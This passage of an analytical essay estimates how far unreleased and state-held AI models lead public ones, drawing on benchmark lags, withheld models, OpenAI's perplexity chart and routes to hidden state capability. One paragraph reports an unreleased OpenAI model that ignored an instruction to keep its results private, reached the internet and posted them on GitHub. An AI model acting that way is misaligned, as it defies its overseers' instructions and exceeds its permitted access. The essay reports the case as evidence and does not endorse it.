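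Newer reports give very different impressions. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covered a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The 3% is a difference in scores, and converting it to a lag requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. When several models score close together near the top of a test, 2.3 points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

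In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind their competitors by up to nine months. The two reports need not conflict, because a small difference in scores on one test can correspond to a long lag.

### What fine-tuning would do to a measured lag

These evaluations mostly test models as their developers released them. CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and a standard agent scaffold. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of each open-weight model, and says its setup therefore probably underestimates their maximum capability slightly, though it did not measure the difference.

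According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. As an illustration, covering a gap of 8 points at that rate takes 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months. This differs from Epoch's figure of four months because the method here is simpler. Each point that fine-tuning adds to an open-weight model shortens the lag by about 26 days, as long as the closed models stay the same.

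| Gain of the open-weight model | Gain of the closed models | Remaining gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 8 points | 6.9 months |
| 3 points | 0 points | 5 points | 4.3 months |
| 3 points | 3 points | 8 points | 6.9 months |
| 3 points | 5 points | 10 points | 8.6 months |

These gains are hypothetical, and three points on an index of many benchmarks would be hard to achieve, because training for one subject may do nothing for the rest. A gain within one domain is more plausible. On CAISI's scale, raising V4 Pro's success rate on a task from 42% to 55% would be worth about 100 points. V4 Pro matched GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which implies progress of about 54 points a month. Gaining 100 points would therefore shorten the lag by almost two months.

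The right row of the table depends on why the lag is being measured. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model as they like but have far less freedom with a closed one, so it makes sense to add the gain from fine-tuning only to the open-weight models when estimating what attackers could soon do with public weights. An evaluator who wants to compare how good the developers are has to fine-tune both groups of models equally. OpenAI did not do this when it compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals.

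Equal training could even lengthen the lag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it most helped the models whose developers had prepared them least for the test. If the makers of open-weight models already prepare more thoroughly for public benchmarks, their models have less to gain on those benchmarks than closed models do. On private tests, equal training might instead shorten the lag, which would bring the two lags in the analysis of 17 benchmarks closer together. None of the published estimates includes the experiment that would settle this.

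A lag measured in months also leaves out the advantage of a lower price. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run the DeepSeek model 71 times. The extra runs may not help much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but a comparison that gives both models the same number of attempts doesn't count any benefit from them.

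### Release dates and unreleased models

All these lags are between released models. CAISI plots the most capable publicly released models of each country, and Epoch leaves out any model without enough public benchmark results. Epoch points out that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the real gap between open and closed models may be larger than its estimate. A Chinese company could also have a better model than any it has released, which would make the real gap between the countries smaller.

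Even when a developer releases a model, it may have had the capability well before the release date. Suppose an American company finishes a model and tests it for five months before release. Eight months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally capable model, which it finished one month earlier. The releases are eight months apart, but the Chinese company reached the capability 12 months after the American one. If the two companies' delays were swapped and the releases were still eight months apart, the Chinese company would have reached the capability only four months later.

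## Estimating what AI companies have not released

Outsiders can often work out how long a company had a model before releasing it, because companies and their employees later reveal much of what they held back. Outsiders can then compare what the public evidence suggested at the time with what the company had.

### Models that companies held back

Two of the longest known delays between developing a model and releasing it were at OpenAI. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. The project behind o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023 at the latest.

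OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it four months later, as the think tank America First Policy Institute recounts in *Under the Radar*. The public also knew about OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model before anyone outside the company could use it. After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the olympiad model would stay unreleased for months.

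Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview secret for a shorter time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company was privately warning government officials about the model. On 7 April, Anthropic published test results and began giving access to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

| Model | Existed by | Outsiders learned of it | Outsiders could test it | Did earlier public results point to it? |
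|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023, apart from rumours | March 2023 | To progress, but not to how much |
| o1 | November 2023, in some early form | September 2024, apart from rumours about Q* | September 2024 | Hardly |
| o3 | December 2024 | December 2024 | April 2025 | Yes, o1 did |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for months | To better mathematics, but not to a gold medal that summer |
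| Claude Mythos Preview | About early March 2026 | By 29 March 2026 | From April 2026, by invitation | To its general level, but not to its hacking ability |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Mid-July 2026 | August 2026 | No release planned | To some improvement on Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Only its proofs | Yes, an unreleased model's results in May did |
| Research version of Claude | November 2026 | November 2026 | Only its proof | To strong mathematics, but not to this proof |

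The last column is a matter of judgement. The second column gives the latest possible date for every model except GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, so some models may have existed for longer than the table suggests.

For most of a year, outsiders did not know for certain that GPT-4 or o1 existed, but they could use each model as soon as OpenAI announced it. They learned of most later models fairly soon but then had to wait for access, and some never got it. Fable 5, the public successor to Mythos Preview, is based on what Anthropic (2026) calls a new model, so outsiders who test it are not testing Mythos Preview.

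The table can't include models that nobody has disclosed. Suppose a company finishes ten models, reveals eight of them after three months on average and never mentions the other two. An analyst would calculate an average delay of three months without knowing that the other two models exist. The observed delays therefore can't rule out that a company has kept a model secret for two years.

However, the number of unreleased models is weak evidence of how good they are. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and a company would have no reason to release most failed or minor variants.

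### Mira Murati's statement

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* concluded that a large improvement was unlikely soon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised large language models, saw her statement as confirmation that progress from scaling had plateaued.

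OpenAI released o1 three months later. Buck and Anders describe it as much better than earlier models in some areas. The project was at least seven months old when Murati spoke.

Murati's statement may still have been accurate in the sense she intended. She was comparing OpenAI's internal models with its free service, which had just received GPT-4o, and the two may have performed similarly on everyday tasks. The June version of o1 may also have been weaker than the one OpenAI released in September. Murati named no model, task or test, so nobody can settle this without scores for the June version.

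o1 improved most in reasoning, which contradicted The Decoder's earlier argument that the fundamental abilities of language models had not advanced significantly since GPT-4, particularly in logic. An unreleased model can be close to the public ones on average and far ahead on one kind of problem. Marcus's argument was about scaling. A plateau in the returns to larger models would not have ruled out o1's gains, which came largely from RL that taught the model to reason before answering.

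An analyst who took the Q* rumours seriously would have made a better prediction than one who relied on the executive's statement. That doesn't show that rumours are a good method in general, since people tend to forget the ones that turn out to be wrong.

### Did trends predict Claude Mythos Preview?

Analysts can also estimate an unreleased model's ability by extending the trend of released models. Mythos Preview is a useful test of this method because Anthropic published its results while the public could not use it, and outsiders already had trend lines to compare those results with.

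The results for Mythos Preview seem contradictory. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the model substantially exceeded AISI's trends for cyber tasks. Marcus argued that it was close to the trend on the more general Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic (2026) called it "a striking leap" over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks.

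All three statements can be true, partly because an average can hide a jump in one subject. Imagine an index that averages 20 subjects and rises by 14 points a year. Two months after the last leading model, the trend predicts a gain of 2.3 points. If a new model gains 2 points in 19 subjects and 16 points in cybersecurity, its average gain is 2.7 points, close to the trend. In cybersecurity alone, it is nearly a year ahead of the trend. Epoch's index isn't a simple average, but a jump in a subject that few of its benchmarks cover would have a similarly small effect.

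A modest general improvement can also greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time, with no chance to retry, would finish the attack in about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). At 97% per step, it would finish 38%. The actual relationship is more complicated because steps differ in difficulty and agents can often recover from mistakes, but a small rise in reliability can still determine whether an attack succeeds.

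Anthropic's "leap" has a different starting point from either trend. If a company's last model was five points behind the industry's best, its next model could gain seven points and beat the old record by only two. The scores may also come from different versions of an index. Anthropic renamed its own version of Epoch's index the day after it published the Mythos Preview system card, to avoid confusion with the public version.

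The general trend would have given a reasonable estimate of Mythos Preview's overall level in March 2026, but a poor one of what the model could do to a computer network. Even the cyber-specific trend would have given too low an estimate, and one case is not enough to show how large such errors usually are.

Such surprises are likely when there are many abilities to track. If each of 20 abilities has an independent 5% chance of jumping well above its trend in the next model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst could predict the average correctly every time and still underestimate a dangerous ability in most generations of models. Fitting a separate trend to each ability helps, but an extrapolated score is a central estimate and can't be used as an upper bound.

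Insiders at AI companies aren't necessarily better than outsiders at estimating what their competitors have not released. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models as powerful as Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, although Axios had reported that OpenAI was already working on similar ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made a similar advance in cybersecurity, later that month.

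### Estimates of the gap

The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026. It gives no calculation for this figure, but attributes the delay to the weeks staff need to train a model to refuse harmful requests, lower its running costs and improve it on important tasks. Its only dated example is o3, which would suggest a delay of four months, but OpenAI had already announced o3, so it was not undisclosed during those months. The two-month estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

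Buck and Anders reach a similar number for a different quantity. They ask how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much as he would from a job at a leading AI company. Their median guess is 2.5 months, assuming the researcher is well connected and already hears a good deal of gossip. The estimate covers everything useful for AI safety, including how companies train their models' character and how their managers react to bad news. Buck and Anders consider such knowledge more important than early news of capabilities.

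On capabilities alone, they think employees now learn things only slightly earlier than outsiders. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them, and employees know few of their competitors' secrets. They also mention that DeepSeek V3 surprised most people, including staff at American companies. The estimates of two months and 2.5 months are close, but one measures a lead in ability and the other measures the value of inside information, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either.

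By contrast, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models significantly more capable than public systems, according to the summary in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the lead is in mathematics, science and AI research, and some of these models may never reach the public.

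The report also described a "widening gap". According to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, this is the gap between what the best systems can do and what people can control. It could widen even if the companies released every model on the day they finished it.

Employees' testimony is valuable because they have seen the unreleased models. But none of the three summaries includes a score or a number of months, and employees who worry about a model may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that a substantial gap existed in some subjects that November, but we can't reliably estimate the gap's size from it.

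The earlier estimates may also have been right for their time. Buck and Anders wrote before Anthropic had released any successor to Mythos Preview. They expected competition to shrink the information gap in the short term, but said this could reverse if one company pulled ahead and felt less pressure to release. The America First Policy Institute thought the gap was probably already widening, because companies had begun to give their best models to selected partners first. Later events are consistent with a wider gap, though companies' publicly stated reasons concern safety more than a comfortable lead.

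### Why months do not measure ability

A delay tells an analyst when a company had a model. To estimate how much better that model was than the public ones, the analyst also needs the rate of progress. If the best model in the industry is a fixed number of months ahead of the best public one, and Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the model's lead would be as follows:

| Time ahead of the public frontier | Lead on Epoch's index |
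|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points |
| 4 months | 4.7 points |
| 7 months | 8.2 points |
| 10 months | 11.7 points |

In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 8 points, so a company that kept its best model secret for seven months could lead the best released models by the same margin.

A company can also lose its lead while it withholds a model. If it withholds a model for ten months and a competitor releases an equally good one in the meantime, the public is no longer behind. A company can also overtake its own withheld model. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The number of months since OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1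 therefore doesn't measure the current gap.

Conversely, a model only weeks old can do things that no public model can. This matters most for the mathematics models, whose advantage in other subjects is unknown. Calling them "two months ahead" could be accurate on a general index but badly misleading about their ability to prove theorems.

### What companies disclose themselves

Outsiders would need fewer estimates if companies published what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic published some of this information about Model 2 in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

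According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 had scored 50.3%. Model 2's apparent lead is therefore 12.5 points over Mythos 5 but only 8.0 over Mythos Preview, so an analyst who assumed that each new model beats the last would have chosen the wrong baseline.

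Outsiders could not have got these figures any other way, but they also could not repeat the test. The report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it appeared. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. If a developer's own tests have reached their ceiling, outsiders could not tell how capable the model is even if they saw all the results.

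Companies also choose what to disclose and when. In May 2026, OpenAI publicised the mathematical results of an unreleased model. The same model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* found that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicising the mathematical results. During those two months, an analyst who relied on the company's announcements would have known about the model's mathematical success but not about this failure.

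The law gives outside analysts little information about unreleased models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. According to Transformer, these reports go privately to a state office, and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. Analysts also can't extrapolate from past releases for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

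Some outputs of an unreleased model are good evidence of what it can do. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, made with the help of a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, only some of which included Lean proofs.

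A correct proof sets a lower bound on what a mathematician and a model could do together, and others can check it without access to the model. The proof doesn't show how much of the work the mathematician did, how many attempts failed or what the computing cost. If a company publishes only its successes, its model could be solving one open problem in two or one in a thousand. For readers to tell which, the company would have to name the problems before the model tries them, then report every result.

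### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charted how well the company's base models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to the latest ones. He proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor AI systems better.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss used in the emergence law. A value of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is e^−0.99, or 37%, assuming natural logarithms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that it is measured on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models did not see in training.

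| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | An unnamed model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't specify |

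The chart gives outsiders direct evidence that OpenAI has a more capable model than those it has released. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, with a further gap between the two. Pachocki doesn't name the model at 0.76, so it is unclear whether the mathematics results came from a base model that is still unreleased or from one that a released product is also built on.

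Log-perplexity would have been a poor way to detect some of the models OpenAI held back earlier. thezvi notes that base models changed little on the same chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI developed o1 and o3 in that period, and their advances came mainly from RL and long reasoning. Someone who tracked only the pretraining figure in early 2024 would have seen almost no sign of o1. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

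The figure also doesn't indicate which abilities will appear. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance what would emerge at each level, and he has the same uncertainty about 0.68 to 0.70. Outsiders can't use the emergence law to predict these abilities, because they can't fine-tune OpenAI's earlier base models to fit it.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had access to the same test code. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. These figures suggest that the two base models predict OpenAI's code about equally well, but they don't show that Microsoft's finished products are as capable as OpenAI's.

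The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's sudden improvement in 2026 may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small. A change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have distorted the earlier part of the curve. An outside auditor could check most of this by running the models on a larger sample of private code and publishing only the scores.

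## Inferring what a state holds

Companies eventually reveal much of what they hold back, because they want to sell the model or its successor. States have less reason to do so, and an intelligence agency can keep a method secret for decades. Outsiders can still narrow down which abilities a state might have by asking how it could have obtained each one.

A state can acquire a hidden AI capability in four main ways: fine-tuning an open-weight model on data that only it has, arranging privileged access to a company's model, stealing or copying a model, or secretly training its own from scratch. Tests on released models provide useful evidence about some of these routes but almost none about others.

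| Route | What results on released models show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open weights on secret data | A lower bound on what the state could do with the same model | The state's data and engineers, observed operations |
| Privileged access to a company's model | The ability of the closest released model | Contracts, officials' statements, company staff on site |
| Theft or copying | A lower bound on what a thief could do, if the stolen model is a released one | Signs of intrusion, suspicious queries, chips to run the model |
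| A secret model trained from scratch | At most that the ability is feasible | Chips, power, specialist staff, spending |

### Fine-tuning open weights on secret data

This route needs the fewest resources and leaves the fewest traces. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing. A state could do far more on a few servers in an existing building, so satellite images and records of chip sales can't rule it out.

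An early documented example is ChatBIT, a Chinese model for answering military questions. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which six researchers described the model. Some of them worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They had built ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

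The paper proves that researchers linked to the Chinese military could obtain and fine-tune the weights despite the ban, but not that the military put ChatBIT into service. The researchers claimed good results without explaining how they measured them, and a Meta executive questioned how much so few records could add. ChatBIT's makers published it, so it wasn't a hidden capability. If a similar team had kept its work secret, outsiders would probably have no sign of it.

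Evaluators can imitate this route by using public data in place of the state's. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did so with a seven-figure computing budget, which a large intelligence agency could easily exceed. The data is harder to imitate, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks has records of its successes and failures and may know of software flaws it has never reported to the manufacturers.

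These records would add little to a latent ability, but they could matter a lot if the score is still rising when the public data runs out. Suppose 500 examples bring a model to 40%, 1,000 to 50% and 2,000 to 60%. Each doubling adds ten points, so an agency with 8,000 comparable examples might reach 80%. The gains could also level off before that, and nobody without the extra data can check.

### Privileged access to a company's model

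The best-documented case of privileged access is the use of Claude Mythos by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and conducts cyber operations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model 12 days earlier and had publicly named only 12 of the organisations with access. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations.

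The Financial Times later found that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and customise the model for particular tasks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. In August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the agency was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in live operations.

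These reports are good evidence that a state had access to a model the public could not use, but they don't show what the NSA could do with it. If Anthropic's engineers customised the model successfully, it may perform better on the agency's tasks than you would expect from the company's published results.

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. This claim has been widely repeated, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that the official who spoke to the Associated Press made a narrower one, that intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own systems as an exercise and it found weaknesses within hours. The official did not say that it exploited them in that time. Agencies testing their own networks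 may also give a model a starting point that a foreign attacker would lack, so the exercise is weak evidence of what the NSA could do to another country's systems.

Defense One explains that NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving it only for security testing. An agency with its own copy can use it on secret data without showing the company its queries, and the company can't simply switch it off. If the agreement allows fine-tuning, the agency can combine a company's best model with the government's own data.

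At least one American AI company has publicly agreed to put its model weights on a government computer. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. This shows that a company will provide its weights for secret work. But OpenAI was selling its reasoning models to the public at the time, so the arrangement is not evidence that the government has a better model than the company.

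It is less clear where the NSA's copy of Mythos runs. The Next Web reports that the agency is authorised to use Mythos on classified networks, which could mean either a local copy or a secure connection to a company's service. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls, so those users apparently did not have a copy they could keep running.

Access to a model also differs between US agencies. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had no access to Mythos, as Axios reported two days after its story about the NSA. Other federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in August, a month after the public. A claim that a state "has" a model should therefore include the agency and the date.

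The NSA's interest in company models is some evidence that it has no better secret model of its own. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum from June that directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency with something much better would need Anthropic's help less, particularly while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. But it might still want to know what adversaries could buy, so its interest doesn't rule out a secret model.

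### Theft and copying

A state that steals a model's weights gets nearly all the benefit of the developer's spending on training. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The state still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

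If outsiders can use the stolen model through the company's service, tests there give a lower bound on the thief's capability. The thief may be able to do considerably more by removing the safeguards and fine-tuning the weights. The America First Policy Institute is more worried about the theft of undisclosed models, which could give an adversary abilities that the US government lacks. This is plausible, but the institute cites no case of it happening.

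The known incidents involve access to a model, not possession of its weights. At least one unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, and some Goldman Sachs bankers connected to Hong Kong lost their access because of concerns that the Chinese government might obtain it. A company can take the capability away from a group by cutting off its access, unless the group has the weights.

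A state can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the original's outputs. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this to imitate its models at lower cost. Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in released Chinese models, such as unusual mistakes shared with Claude, but they can't check a copy that stays inside an intelligence agency. Distillation also requires many outputs from the original, so an unreleased model is much harder to copy unless an insider helps.

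A high score on a public test shows only that a model would be worth stealing. To conclude that a state holds a stolen copy, an analyst would need evidence of the theft itself, such as company logs of a large data transfer or of thousands of accounts sending similar queries.

### A secret model trained from scratch

A state that trains its own frontier model has much more to hide. For example, 100,000 AI chips that each draw about 1.5 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, need about 150 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 125,000 American homes. The state also has to buy the chips, build or take over data centres, and recruit engineers whom private companies pay extremely well.

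Fine-tuning leaves so little trace that we learn almost nothing from finding no evidence of it. Someone would probably notice the construction, the missing chips or the departure of well-known researchers if a state ran a project this large, so finding no evidence of one is a much better reason to doubt that it exists.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* questions how reliable these signs will remain. It is about companies that might secretly use AI to speed up their own research, but most of its reasoning also applies to states. A satellite image shows a data centre but not the programs running in it, and the centres that serve ordinary customers look much like those that would run a secret model. A small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the project's managers could monitor every message those workers sent. Leaks would become less likely because fewer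 people would be involved.

The essay still calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely. Its middle estimate of the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion. The whole US intelligence budget is roughly $100 billion a year, so even $10 billion would be hard to hide in it. The argument about AI workers also holds only if the state already has very capable AI. It could help explain how a state extends a lead, but a state that is behind would first have to catch up some other way.

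Staffing can be evidence of a secret project if the jobs are specific enough. In September 2026, *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed a Washington Post report that the NSA planned a new organisation for AI, to be fully running by mid-January 2027. This suggests that the agency will do more with AI, but it would need such an organisation whether it trained its own models or used Anthropic's. Hiring many pretraining specialists, together with large chip purchases that no known project explains, would be better evidence of a secret model.

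All this concerns large general models. With ordinary equipment and excellent private data, a state could train a small model to recognise radar signals or transcribe a rare language. It may well lead the world in such narrow tasks without having a general model comparable to GPT or Claude.

### The cryptography precedents

People who believe that states have secret leads in AI often point to cryptography, where this has happened at least twice.

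In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed an equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, although its lead over academic researchers on Cocks's method had lasted only about four years.

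The second lead lasted longer. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted text. The NSA already knew of the technique and wanted it kept secret, and IBM agreed. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that the team had already known about it.

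Outsiders could have suspected this before he confirmed it. Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted their attack surprisingly well and that small changes to its internal tables could make it much weaker. The designers had apparently chosen the tables with the attack in mind, so the published cipher contained indirect evidence of a secret method. IBM's silence shows that a private company can help a state keep a technical secret for nearly two decades.

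The main objection to applying these precedents to AI is that the discoveries needed a few gifted mathematicians, such as Clifford Cocks, and hardly any equipment. A state can hide a group like that more easily than a 150-megawatt data centre. The NSA also dominated cryptography in the early 1970s, when few academics worked on it, whereas private companies employ many of the leading AI specialists and own much of the computing power.

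But some advances in AI resemble those in cryptography. A small team could develop a better training recipe, a prompt that gets much more out of a public model, or a method for checking thousands of suspected software flaws. The precedents therefore make it more believable that a state has a secret way of using public weights than that it has secretly trained a stronger model.

A secret idea could also greatly reduce the computing needed for training. With a tenfold reduction, the data centre in the illustration would need 15 megawatts instead of 150 and would be much easier to hide. How strongly the precedents suggest that a secret frontier model is possible depends on whether a state could make such a discovery before the companies, which have many more people looking for one. That seems unlikely for any particular discovery, but DES is a reason not to dismiss the possibility entirely.

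### A worked probability

An analyst can use probabilities to combine evidence from public tests with evidence about a state. Suppose she gives a 0.5 chance that an ability is feasible with current methods and, if it is feasible, a 0.4 chance that the state has it. The state can't have an infeasible ability, so the chance that it has this one is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20.

A university then fine-tunes an open-weight model and demonstrates the ability in public. The ability is now certain to be feasible, so the chance that the state has it doubles to 0.40, although the analyst has learned nothing about the state itself.

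Suppose instead that the university tries and fails, and that its test would miss a feasible ability 70% of the time. The test always fails if the ability is infeasible. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the ability is feasible after the failure is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41.

Multiplying by 0.4 gives about 0.16. The failed test lowered the chance by less than four percentage points, while a successful one would have raised it by 20. This is consistent because the analyst had put the chance of failure at 85%, so a failure provided little new information.

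As with any null result, the effect of a failure depends on how often the test misses a real ability.

| Chance of missing a feasible ability | Chance that the state has it after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.19 |

Experiments on password-locked models give a rough idea of the miss rate.

The calculation also assumes that the result of the public test doesn't change the 0.4. In practice, some feasible abilities are easier than others, and an easy one is more likely both to show up in a public test and to be in the state's hands. Suppose a feasible ability is equally likely to be easy or hard. The university finds an easy one half the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The state has an easy one with probability 0.6 and a hard one with probability 0.2. The averages are the same as before, but the results change:

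| | If difficulty is ignored | If difficulty is included |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a public success | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| After a public failure | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Either result now changes the estimate more, because a success suggests the ability is easy and a failure suggests it is hard. If the public researchers and the state use very different methods, the link between their results is weaker and the simpler calculation is more accurate.

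The 0.4 can become wrong for other reasons. If the university needed $100 million of computing, its success doesn't show that a state with $1 million to spend could develop the ability. If it published the fine-tuned weights, the state can download them, and the chance that it has the ability soon approaches 1. If the demonstration was mistaken, for instance because the model found the answers online, it shouldn't raise the chance at all. And if researchers publish only their successes, an analyst who hears nothing doesn't know whether a test failed or never took place.

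Evidence about the state itself also belongs in the 0.4, which covers every route. As an invented example, the state might have a 25% chance of obtaining a feasible ability by fine-tuning open weights, 10% through a company, 8% by theft and 3% by training a secret model. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is

1 − (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97) ≈ 0.40.

If investigators then prove that the state has no secret model, the figure falls only to 0.38. So a debate about secret supercomputers can take up most of the attention but barely change the estimate. The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a state with excellent engineers can more easily use several of them. If they are dependent in this way, the same four chances combine to somewhat less than 0.40.

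### What observed operations prove

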